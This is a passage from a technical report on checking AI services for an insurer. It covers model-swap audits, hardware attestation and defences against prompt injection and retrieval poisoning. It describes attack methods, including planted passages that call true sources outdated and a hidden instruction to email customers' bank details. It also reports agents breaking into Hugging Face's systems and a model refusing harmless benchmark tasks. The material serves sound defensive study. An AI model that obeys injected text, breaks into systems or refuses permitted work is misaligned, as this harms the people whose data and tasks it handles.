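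Ordinary benchmarks can also fail to reveal that one model has been swapped for another. A model that one reseller offered as GPT-4o-mini had the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9% and the official GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6%. The difference was clear only on a mathematics competition, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3% and the official GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4%.

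### How a test can work from text alone

*API-TAIL* is a test for open-weight models, and the auditor needs a copy of the claimed model. A program runs each returned answer through that copy to find the probability *p* that the model gives to every token. The surprisal of a token is −log *p*, so unlikely tokens have high values. The program compares the answer's total surprisal with the total it would expect if the model had written the answer:

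z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

Answers from the claimed model mostly have a *z* near 0 and rarely one above 3. A different model tends to produce some words that the claimed model would rarely use, which raises *z*.

The test has to allow for legitimate differences in settings, such as repetition penalties and temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. These differences shift *z* for the whole batch, whereas a provider that swaps the model on one request in ten shifts it for only some of the answers. The program therefore finds the temperature that brings *z* for the batch as a whole closest to zero, then counts the answers that are still above 3. In a batch of 200, it allows between five and eight such answers, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

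On 26 honest endpoints, the test raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits. When another model supplied 10% of the 200 answers, the test detected the swap in at least 69% of audits in 13 of 16 settings, for less than $0.16 in API charges. It performed worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and in one such setting it detected no swaps.

API-TAIL is also poor at detecting 4-bit weights, the easiest way for a hosting company to save money. Eight endpoints served them and passed nearly every audit of short answers, perhaps partly because API-TAIL's calibration counts some 4-bit copies as legitimate. An endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt, however, failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports better results for 4-bit copies. Its audit caught a 4-bit copy of a 4-billion-parameter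 model with every type of question, but caught copies of smaller models with only some types. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a method aimed at quantised substitutes. In API-TAIL's comparison, where every test had to accept the same range of legitimate settings, that method never caught a 10% swap to another model.

An auditor cannot get the weights of closed models such as GPT-5, so has to compare the suspect service with the official one. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask both services to pick a letter, number or colour from a list. Each model consistently picks some options more often than others, so different models' picks follow different distributions. With five such questions and 250 requests, the test had high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models, at an estimated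 cost of $0.003 to $0.048 per audit. This test, too, can flag an honest provider that changes the settings. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools the models call rather than their wording, and it distinguished all 630 pairs of model versions tested.

A dishonest provider can try to recognise an audit. A customer who asks for a random colour 50 times is fairly easy to spot, and Miao and colleagues warn that a relay could send such requests to the genuine model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* adds that a provider can randomly mix answers from the genuine model and a substitute to make the substitution harder to detect. The insurer would do better to audit with real claims, which look like the rest of its traffic.

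These tests all use a batch of answers. To show which model wrote a single disputed draft, or whether the filter ran, the insurer needs evidence from the computer that processed the request.

### Remote attestation step by step

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body, defined the roles in remote attestation in RFC 9334 (2023). The *attester* is the machine that must prove its state. The *verifier* checks the proof, and the *relying party*, here the insurer, decides what to do with the result. A *reference value provider* supplies the expected hashes of approved software. An *endorser*, usually the chip manufacturer, vouches for the hardware's signing keys.

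For the insurer, the procedure could go like this:

1. An assessor inspects the serving program, the filter and the settings, and gives the verifier their hashes along with the hash of the model file.
2. The insurer sends the hosting company's machine a nonce, a fresh random number that prevents the machine from replaying an old response.
3. The machine hashes each piece of software as it loads, which is called measurement. The hardware signs the hashes and the nonce to produce the evidence.
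4. The verifier traces the signature back to the manufacturer, compares the hashes with the reference values and signs its verdict.
5. The insurer applies its own rules to the verdict. For example, it might send claims only if every hash matches and the chip has its latest security updates.

Working services use much the same division. Arm documents a service with separate components for appraising evidence, supplying reference values and releasing keys. Intel offers a verifier that covers its own processors and NVIDIA's GPUs. This is convenient, but Intel is then judging evidence from processors it makes, so a cautious customer may prefer an independent verifier.

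RFC 9711 (2025) defines a common format, the Entity Attestation Token. A token is a signed list of claims about a device and its software, written in JSON or a more compact binary form. A simplified token from the hosting company might look like this, with invented values:

```
Nonce:            7c41...e09b  (sent by the insurer)
Issued:           1 June 2026, 09:30 UTC
Hardware:         processor and GPU models, firmware versions
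Debugging:        disabled
Measurements:     serving program    e7b2...440c
                  bank-detail filter 18fa...c673
                  settings           b09d...2e51
                  model weights      c3f6...91da
Connection key:   5a2e...f748
Signature:        made with the hardware's attestation key
```

RFC 9711 doesn't require a token to identify an AI model, so two valid tokens can prove very different things. Many systems start the serving program before loading the weights. Unless the program then adds a hash of the weights to the evidence, the token identifies the software but not the model.

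Without the connection key, the hosting company could also show the insurer a token from an attested machine and send the claims to a different machine. The insurer can use the key in the token to encrypt each claim so that only the attested machine can read it.

Every approved update changes a hash, so someone has to inspect the new version and publish new reference values. A provider that updates its software daily would need very quick assessors or a customer willing to accept the provider's own reference values. If the customer accepts the provider's values, the token shows that the provider ran the software it intended to run, which may not be the software the contract requires.

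### Confidential computing on GPUs

Language models run mostly on GPUs, and NVIDIA first offered this kind of protection with its H100 generation. In confidential mode, the GPU works with a protected environment on the main processor, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The two encrypt the data they exchange, and the verifier needs evidence from both chips.

A question and its answer are small, so encrypting them adds little delay. In a 2024 benchmark on H100s, Zhu, Yin and colleagues found an overhead below 7% for most typical language model queries and close to zero for large models and long texts. Several of these researchers worked for Phala, a company that sells confidential computing. Loading a model takes longer because all its weights have to cross the encrypted link, but the hosting company does this only when it starts a server. NVIDIA says that its newer Blackwell chips run language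 models at nearly the same speed with the protection on. These figures suggest that speed would be a weak reason for the hosting company to refuse attestation.

### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

In autumn 2025, university researchers disclosed three attacks on this hardware, named Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, someone with physical access to a server places a small device between the processor and its memory. The equipment cost about $50 for Battering RAM and under $1,000 for each of the others. Between them, the attacks affected Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

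The theft of attestation keys is the most serious result for a customer. With a stolen key, an attacker can sign evidence for software that isn't running in a protected environment. TEE.fail also shows how an attacker could use this to undermine the attestation of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, because the GPU's evidence depends on the processor beside it.

Intel and AMD replied that they did not design the products to resist physical attacks of this kind. The weakness is in how the processors encrypt memory, so a software update can't fully remove it from servers already in use. A manufacturer can revoke a stolen key only after someone discovers the theft.

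The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider with guarded buildings and wants protection from that provider's remote administrators. It is much less reassuring when the customer suspects the machine's owner, such as a small reseller with unlimited physical access to its own servers and a financial reason to forge evidence. The insurer should therefore ask where the hardware is and who can open the racks, and could accept tokens only from machines that an assessor has seen.

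### TRACE

Attestation tokens describe a machine, but a company that uses AI agents may also want a record of the rules the agents ran under and the tools they called. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open specification for such records. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing software, introduced it in June 2026. On 25 August, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would provide neutral governance and that the technical work would take place at the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute helped develop the specification.

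TRACE combines existing standards. Its records are RFC 9711 tokens, and it uses SLSA for build records and SCITT, an IETF design, for transparency logs. The project's page on PyPI, a site for Python software, is titled *TRACE v0.1* and includes an example record for a payments agent. The last column below is an assessment of who or what vouches for each field.

| Field | Content in the example | Basis for trusting it |
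|---|---|---|
| Runtime | AMD SEV-SNP and a hash of the software | The chip |
| Model | Provider, name, version and hash of the weights | The attested software if it loads the weights, otherwise the provider's word |
| Policy | Hash of the rules, marked "enforce" | The attested software |
| Data class | "confidential" | Whoever labelled the data |
| Tool transcript | A hash, and a count of three calls | The attested software |
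| Build provenance | SLSA level 2 | The build platform |
| Appraisal | "affirming" | The verifier |
| Transparency | Link to an entry in a public log | The log and the people who monitor it |

The model in the example is Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose weights Anthropic does not publish. A customer that calls it through an API never receives the weights, so whoever runs the model would have to supply the hash. The example also has no field for a hash of the user's request or of the final answer, so the record alone could not tie the model to one disputed letter. The record's time of issue, given in seconds since 1970, is in June 2025, while its log entry is dated June 2026. This mismatch is harmless in an illustration, but a real verifier should reject such a record.

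OPAQUE claims more than the specification supports. Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, quotes the company's chief executive as saying that companies could limit what agents may do and "prove what they actually did" if TRACE came into wide use. The project's reference software enforces its rules where an agent calls a tool through MCP, a widely used protocol for connecting models to tools. If the agent acts by another route, such as a direct network connection, that action will be missing from the transcript. The record also can't show that the rules were sensible, because even a policy that allows every payment can be hashed and recorded.

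TRACE's backers argue that written policies don't prove which controls were in force. They cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Decipher's *Linux Foundation Backs New TRACE AI Security Standard* (2026). The argument is sound, but OPAQUE, AMD and Intel all sell products that would benefit if customers began to demand hardware-backed records. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but this figure doesn't show how many organisations use TRACE, because automated systems often download the same package many times.

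PyPI lists version 0.1 as a developer preview that may change in incompatible ways before version 1.0. Version 0.1 supports Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's H100, the technologies that TEE.fail put in doubt. A standard could borrow the list of fields now, but requiring conformity with the specification would be premature.

The Internet-Draft *Verifiable ACRs* (IETF, 2026) proposes a common structure for records of agent conversations, with RFC 9334 evidence about how a machine recorded them. A related Internet-Draft in the IETF archive proposes that an independent party keep the evidence, because operators can alter audit logs they control. Independent custody prevents later changes, but the operator's system still produces the first version of the record.

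### Proofs, fingerprints and recomputation

A customer who doesn't want to rely on a chip has three alternatives. The first is a zero-knowledge proof of a single answer. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights and then proves that the answer came from those weights without revealing them. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) did this for a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. The zkLLMPoT system described earlier reached the same size.

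If the insurer needed 2,000 drafts a day and each proof took 15 minutes, the proofs would occupy 21 GPUs around the clock. A false proof has almost no chance of passing. However, like the proofs of training, these proofs cover a whole-number version of the model, whose answers may differ slightly from those of the usual version. Somebody also has to confirm that the committed weights belong to the advertised model.

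The second alternative is a compact fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it writes. Ong and colleagues presented one such method, TOPLOC, in 2025. For every 32 tokens, it takes the 128 largest values from the model's last layer and packs them into 258 bytes. A 400-token letter needs 13 fingerprints, or about 3.4 kilobytes. A verifier with the same weights checks the letter by running the finished text through the model and confirming that the values match the fingerprints within a tolerance. This takes a single pass, which can be up to 100 times as fast as writing the letter.

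In tests mainly on models of 8 to 10 billion parameters, TOPLOC caught every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. This result covers only the changes tested, and a provider that knew TOPLOC's tolerance could look for a cheaper model that stays within it. SVIP, a 2024 method that trains a small network to recognise a model's activations, missed fewer than 5% of model swaps and had a false alarm rate below 3%.

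The third alternative is to recompute some of the answers. The provider records the random seed for each answer, and the verifier runs the model with the same seed. Numerical non-determinism may change some words even when the provider is honest, so the verifier needs a score and a threshold. DiFR (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) measures how far each token departs from the one the verifier's copy would have chosen. Within 300 tokens, it distinguished 4-bit copies from the original with an AUC above 0.999, meaning a random sample from a 4-bit copy almost always scored worse than one from the original. A variant that also compares compressed activations needed only two tokens.

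API-TAIL's scoring step gives a rough idea of how much compute recomputation takes for larger models. For models of 27 and 31 billion parameters, scoring 200 answers of up to 400 tokens took about eight GPU-minutes.

Fingerprints and recomputation both require the verifier to have the weights. The insurer has them, but a customer of a closed model would need the developer to let an outside auditor do the work. The methods also differ in which of the hosting company's shortcuts they would reveal:

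| Shortcut | Audit from outside | Attestation | Zero-knowledge proof | Fingerprint or recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | Usually | If the token covers the weights | Yes | Yes, on the answers checked |
| 4-bit copy | Often missed | If the token covers the weights | Yes | Yes, on the answers checked |
| Filter switched off | No | If the token covers the filter and settings | If the proof includes the filter | If the verifier filters the claim first |
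| Forged hardware evidence | Not affected | Missed | Not affected | Not affected |

### How many answers to check

Suppose the hosting company sends 5% of the insurer's drafts to the wrong model, and each check is reliable. By the same sampling formula as for poisoned records, the chance that 59 random checks find at least one wrong draft is:

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 95%

This holds whether the company writes 2,000 drafts a day or two million. Checking 59 letters at API-TAIL's scoring speed would take less than three GPU-minutes.

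The insurer should choose which drafts to check only after it has received them, or the company could run the right model whenever it expected a check. The insurer should also sample drafts from the whole day, because if it checks only those from office hours, it won't notice a cheaper model that runs at night. The company should sign each draft and its seed on delivery so that it can't change either one later.

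Rarer swaps take more checks to find. If 1% of drafts come from the wrong model, the insurer needs 299 checks for the same 95% chance of catching at least one. More checks also mean more false alarms. If a check fails 1% of drafts from the right model, 59 checks have a 45% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The insurer should therefore repeat a failed check on another machine before it accuses anyone.

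Random checks offer little protection for a single important decision. If the insurer checks 59 of 2,000 drafts, any one draft has a 3% chance of being checked. The insurer could recheck every draft above a certain value, such as €100,000, and sample the rest.

Attestation and random recomputation would work well together for this contract. Attestation provides evidence for every request and can cover the filter. If the company forged its attestation tokens with a stolen key, the cheaper model's drafts would still fail recomputation.

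### Correct processing and wrong answers

A valid proof of processing does not make an answer right. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, the genuine Gemini-2.5-flash got about one in six medical questions wrong, and the official GPT-4o-mini was wrong about 86% of the time on the mathematics competition. Proofs for those wrong answers would still have been valid.

The attestation, proof and fingerprint would all be valid even if the approved model misread a policy, repeated an error from its training data or followed malicious instructions hidden in an invoice. The insurer's claims handlers therefore still have to check the content of each draft.

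## Keeping untrusted text from redirecting a deployed system

A model can follow instructions hidden in an invoice because it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data. Most software avoids this problem by keeping the two separate. For example, a program can send a database its query and a customer's name separately. The database then stores any command typed into the name field as text instead of running it. Programmers sometimes insert the name into the query itself, a mistake attackers have exploited for decades, but sending the two separately is a well-known remedy.

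Language models have no equivalent remedy. The insurer's software marks each message as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that agent software then joins the whole conversation into one string of text for the model. The marks are part of that text. Training teaches the model to weigh messages differently according to their marks, but nothing forces it to, so the model can treat a retrieved policy, a web page or a tool description as a command.

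In direct prompt injection, the user types the malicious instructions. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts them in content that the model processes for someone else, such as an email or an invoice. In tool poisoning, the attacker puts the instructions in a tool's description. In document-store poisoning, the attacker adds documents containing instructions or just false statements to the collection that a system searches.

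Official texts do not yet make these distinctions well. The *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which Sotiropoulos wrote for the UK government, defines prompt injection as the use of prompts that produce "unintended or harmful outputs", a definition that could cover almost any misuse. ETSI mentions indirect prompt injection in the introduction to EN 304 223 but does not define it.

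### One planted document among millions

The insurer's assistant searches its policy documents before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) reported an attack that planted five texts for each target question in a store of 2,681,468 texts. The system gave the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), such attacks work only if the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among the passages retrieved. The paper presented CorruptRAG, which needs only one planted text because the text describes the correct answer as outdated.

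*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) tested the CorruptRAG attack on four system designs, all using GPT-5-mini. The test used 921 questions, a store of about 2.68 million Wikipedia passages and one planted passage per question. An ordinary system, which retrieves ten passages and answers in one step, gave the attacker's answer to 81.9% of the questions it had answered correctly before the attack. A recursive design, in which the model writes code to work through a much larger set of passages on the topic, did so for 24.4%. The two designs were about equally accurate without the attack. A third design, in which copies of the model debate the passages, failed to answer 41.4% of questions even without the attack, perhaps partly because Korn's version differed from the original.

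Newer models are not clearly safer. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared five single-document attacks on eight models, using 100 questions from each of three datasets. A blunt injected instruction succeeded in 91–99% of cases against GPT-5.2 and 53–57% against GPT-5.5. But CorruptRAG, which claims that other sources are outdated, succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 69–91% of cases. These rates may be somewhat high, because the researchers counted any response containing the wrong answer as a success, even if the response rejected that answer.

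They also tested five defences. AstuteRAG, which has the model check the passages against what it learned in training, cut the attacks' success rate against GPT-5.2 to 4–12%, but attacks on GPT-5-mini still succeeded in 31–77% of cases. RobustRAG, which has the model answer from separate groups of passages and then takes a vote, worked more consistently. Both would probably protect the insurer less well than these figures suggest. A model may have learned the facts in Wikipedia during training, but not the excess on one company's storm policy, and if only one genuine document states that excess, no majority can outvote the false one. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) cites a broader benchmark of 13 poisoning methods, in which combined defences did better than single ones but still left some risk.

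Laboratory tests can also exaggerate the danger. Many working systems split documents into chunks and use a second program, a reranker, to choose among the chunks they retrieve. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that this setup weakens many older attacks. With small chunks, the best chunk of a typical poisoned document kept only 30–34% of the whole document's relevance score, but it needed about 70% to get past the reranker reliably. The researchers then designed an attack for such systems, and its best chunk typically kept 81%. Chunking also does little to stop a planted text of 100 words, the limit in *DenialRAG*, because an ordinary chunk is about that long.

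### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran a fixed test, which uses the same attacks on every model. In its 949 cases, groups of agents did office tasks while reading text that contained injected instructions. Without extra defences, the attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5.

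A low attack rate in such a test can have several causes. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because training had made it prone to refuse anything resembling a security benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the weakest model, had an attack rate of only 2.1%, but it completed only 27.8% of ordinary tasks, so it may have been unable to carry out the attackers' instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's rate of zero may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, and that stronger attacks might succeed.

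Adaptive attackers change their approach after each failure. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. The participants tried to make an agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in the final answer. Every model failed at least some of the time. The organisers plan regular new rounds because fixed benchmarks go out of date, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026.

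According to VentureBeat, companies also use attacking programs that adapt after failed attempts, making as many as 200 attempts. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, but the rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

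The success of attacks also depends on the setting. According to VentureBeat's report on the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, which describes the developer's own tests, no attack succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

| Model | Test | Attacker | Success rate |
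|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Office tasks with several agents | Fixed attacks | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Office tasks with several agents | Fixed attacks | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Public competition | People who adapt | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public competition | People who adapt | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards on | 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
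| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 attempts | 2.0% |

The rates in the table are not directly comparable because some are the share of all attempts that succeeded, while others are the chance of at least one success in a series of attempts. The coding figure for Fable 5 comes from Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that quotes the system card. The blog also lists a rate of 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

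Comparisons within one test do show rapid progress. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, released in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports that no attack on the Opus 5 browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. This is an excellent result, but it is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks. The article adds that OpenAI has acknowledged prompt injection may never be fully solved.

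### Controls from entry to action

The insurer can first control what enters its document store. It can require an authorised employee to sign each policy. It can also number every revision and keep the old versions, so that staff can restore the last good copy if somebody tampers with a policy. But the insurer can't limit the assistant to signed documents, because claims work depends on invoices and emails from strangers.

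The loading program should therefore label every passage with its source and trust level. The label must be in a separate field that only the software can write to, since anyone can type "approved by head office" into a document. Labels can also apply to parts of a page. In a test on copies of Reddit and GitLab, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues marked users' posts as untrusted and the sites' own buttons as trusted (*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026).

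These labels are useful only if the software keeps them throughout processing. When it splits a policy into passages, each passage needs a copy of the label. When a model summarises several passages, the summary takes the lowest trust level among them. Costa and colleagues write this rule with T for trusted, U for untrusted and ⊔ for combining two labels:

T ⊔ T = T

T ⊔ U = U

Labels can protect secrets in a similar way. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. This approach, called information-flow control, is decades old in conventional computing.

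The software can then use values from untrusted text without letting that text determine the system's actions. A garage's invoice can supply the repair cost in a letter, but it can't determine whether the system sends the letter or who receives it. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, can apply such a rule separately to each part of a tool call. For example, a message may quote an untrusted web page, but its recipient has to come from a trusted source. FIDES can also make an exception for answers that the software restricts to yes or no, because one bit is too little to contain an attacker's instructions.

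Restricting permissions limits the damage if the other controls fail. The insurer's assistant needs to look up payments but not make them, so its account in the payments system should be read-only. ETSI already requires organisations to grant an AI system only the permissions it needs to function.

System prompts and tool descriptions need as much protection as program code, because the other controls depend on their being genuine. Kolluri and colleagues exclude tool poisoning from their security guarantee for this reason. The supplier of a tool, or someone who breaks into the supplier's systems, could rewrite its description after the insurer has approved it. The insurer should record a hash of each approved prompt and description, and its software should not load a changed one until somebody has reviewed it. ETSI does not mention tool descriptions in its recommendation on change logs. A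 log would help the insurer investigate such a change, but the hash check is needed to stop it.

### CaMeL and its successors

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, enforces the separation between values and actions outside the model. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the documents, and writes a short program for the task. For a storm claim, the program might look like this:

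```
claim    = read_claim("48213")
passages = search_policies("storm damage excess")
excess   = ask_reader("What is the excess in euros?", passages)
letter   = ask_reader("Draft a decision letter", claim, excess)
save_draft("48213", letter)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It stores the claim and the passages in variables whose contents the planning model never sees. A second model, called `ask_reader` here, reads the untrusted text and returns a value, but it can't call any tools. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks the insurer's rules before every tool call.

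This design guarantees that untrusted text can't add a step to the program. If a retrieved passage contains an instruction to email the customer's bank details to a stranger, the second model may return a wrong value for `excess`, but no email is sent because the program has no line that sends one. Untrusted text can still influence which existing branch the program takes, for example if the program treats claims above €10,000 differently. It can also supply a false value, which is why CaMeL needs rules about data as well as a fixed program. The guarantee assumes that the interpreter has no bugs and that the user's request and the tools are genuine.

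Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if CaMeL protects each one. They asked three agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, and planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The first agent fetched the data safely, but the coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent the email. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents separately, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that contains data from a tool. In their fixed test, the average attack rate across five models was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL.

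The main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. On a set of 112 industrial tasks with no attacks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate for those two models by less than one further point. This is partly because the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output without seeing any of it, so developers must describe the output's format in advance. CaMeL also can't plan new steps from what it reads, so it is unsuited to a request such as "do whatever this customer's email asks". Most of the insurer's claims follow a fixed routine, so it is a fairly good candidate for CaMeL.

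FIDES is more flexible because it lets the planning model open a variable. If the contents are untrusted, FIDES then restricts what the agent may do next. Kolluri and colleagues' system, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES. It gives the planning model information about the security rules, so that the model can avoid breaking them, and lets the model request help from a person. For example, a person can approve an email containing ten tasks once, instead of approving ten separate actions.

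The researchers argue that judging such systems by task completion alone makes them look worse than they are, because ordinary agents usually ask for human approval before every important action. With OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of the tasks in a standard benchmark without any approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent. People are also more likely to read each request when there are fewer of them. However, the researchers assumed that a person would always stop a harmful action, so the results do not cover an employee who approves a malicious email by mistake.

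CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole program before any tool runs. The insurer could use it to reject any program that might issue a payment that a claims handler has not yet approved. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects safe programs.

### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source, usually with the developer's system prompt first, then the user's request and then text from tools. The training examples include conflicts between these sources, and the model learns to follow the higher-ranked one. This method, often called an instruction hierarchy, needs no interpreter or labelled data, and it lets an agent change its plan in response to what it reads. Such training has probably contributed to the falling attack rates in recent system cards.

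Training gives no guarantee, because the model still decides what counts as an instruction and can make mistakes. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which attackers got past a combination of an instruction hierarchy and StruQ, another training method, in 100% of cases. They had similar success against 12 other defences that rely on a model's judgement. Current models are much harder to fool, but a company with millions of requests a day still has to plan for rare failures. CaMeL's interpreter, by contrast, blocks an unplanned tool call however persuasive the text is.

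The two approaches work well together because a model that usually ignores injected text produces fewer bad values, and the interpreter limits the harm when the model fails to ignore it. Neither can verify a plain statement such as "the excess is €0", so the insurer needs approved, signed documents for that.

### A malicious policy document at the insurer

Suppose a contractor who can upload files to the insurer's document store adds a page called "Storm cover guidance 2026". It states that the excess for storm damage is €0 and that documents giving €500 are outdated. It also contains an instruction for the assistant to email the customer's bank details to an outside address. A claims handler then asks the assistant to draft a decision on a storm claim.

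| Stage | Without the controls | With the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | The page joins the 20,000 policy documents | The store labels it "contractor, untrusted, version 1" |
| Search | The assistant finds the page and treats it like any other policy | The passage keeps its label |
| Planning | The model reads the page and decides to send an email | The planning model never sees the page, so the program has no email step |
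| Reading | The model takes the excess to be €0 | The second model also returns €0, with the label "untrusted" |
| Drafting | The letter offers €500 too much | The interpreter rejects an excess from an untrusted source and alerts the claims handler |
| Permissions | The email tool sends the bank details | The assistant has no email tool |
| Investigation | Staff can't tell which letters relied on the page | The log lists every draft that used version 1 |

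The false €0 excess is harder to stop than the email, because only one rule catches it, while two controls would block the email. If the contractor persuaded a manager to approve the page, its label would change to "trusted" and €0 would appear in every storm letter until a claims handler noticed. CaMeL would still keep the hidden instruction away from the planning model, because it hides all retrieved text. FIDES hides only untrusted text, so the planning model would see the instruction and might follow it, although the assistant would still have no email tool.

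### What a standard can require

A standard can require trust labels, limited permissions and logs today, because an assessor can check each of them directly. For example, the assessor can add a harmless test document to the store and see whether its label carries over to the draft letter. For systems that can move money or disclose personal data, a standard could also require software outside the model to check every such action. The standard shouldn't prescribe CaMeL itself, because the design works poorly for some tasks and researchers are still finding and repairing gaps in it.

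No standard can yet guarantee that a model will never obey injected text, because testers can try only a finite number of attacks and the next attacker may think of another. EN 304 223 comes close to demanding such a guarantee by requiring developers and operators to ensure that AI systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks". No current language model could meet a literal reading of this requirement on its own. A more realistic standard would require providers to publish their measured attack success rates, along with the number of attempts, the setting, the safeguards in use and whether the attacker could adapt. These details matter because the rate for Opus 4.6 ranged from zero to 78.6% depending on the setting and the safeguards.

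## Marking generated content so that its origin can be checked

Evidence of how a request was processed usually stays with the companies that ran the model. A customer who receives the insurer's letter or a claims handler who opens a photo of a dented car does not have this evidence, but may need to know whether an AI system produced the letter or photo. The insurer's data team may need to know too, because generated text and pictures end up on the web and in company files, where programs collect them as training data or retrieve them as evidence. Training on such data can pass on another model's preferences, as in the Phantom Transfer experiments.

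Developers can mark content in two main ways. A content credential is signed metadata that travels with a file, and a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the words or pixels.

### How content credentials work

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the specification for content credentials. When an image generator makes a picture of a damaged car, its software adds a credential in roughly these steps:

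1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the picture, such as that an AI system created it.
2. It hashes the picture and records the hash as another assertion. Dublin Core, a metadata organisation, calls this link between the record and the file's bytes a hard binding.
3. It lists the hashes of all the assertions in a claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key whose certificate identifies the company.
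5. It packs everything into a manifest and usually embeds this in the file. The hash in step 2 skips the bytes that hold the manifest, or adding the manifest would break it.

According to C2PA (2025), the group chose established technology where it could, including X.509 certificates, the type that websites use.

The contents list of an earlier edition of C2PA's *Content Credentials* shows the order of checks. The recipient's software finds the latest manifest and its claim, then checks the signature, the timestamp and whether the certificate has been revoked. It then checks the assertions and any earlier manifests, and finally compares the picture with its hash. It also checks that the certificate's issuer is on a trust list, because otherwise a forger could sign with a home-made certificate in the name of a camera company.

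When someone edits the picture in software that supports credentials, the program adds a new manifest that refers to the old one. C2PA has standard terms for actions, such as "created", "opened" and "edited", and each action can have its own AI indicator. With this provenance record for the file, a reader can distinguish a photograph later retouched with AI from a picture generated with AI from the start.

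Version 2.3 of C2PA's specification, *Content Credentials* (2026), is dated 5 January. Version 2.4 followed in April with a dedicated field for disclosing AI use, according to Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026), a guide for advertisers. C2PA has also proposed its specification as an ISO standard (project number ISO 22144). A related standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — JPEG Trust* (2025), is already published and due for revision. A contract or standard that requires content credentials should therefore name the version it means.

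### How a watermark hides in words and pixels

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then picks one partly at random. Watermarking lets a secret key influence that choice. In the simplest method, the key and the previous token divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the software makes green tokens slightly more likely. Readers see ordinary text, but a detector with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens:

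z = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

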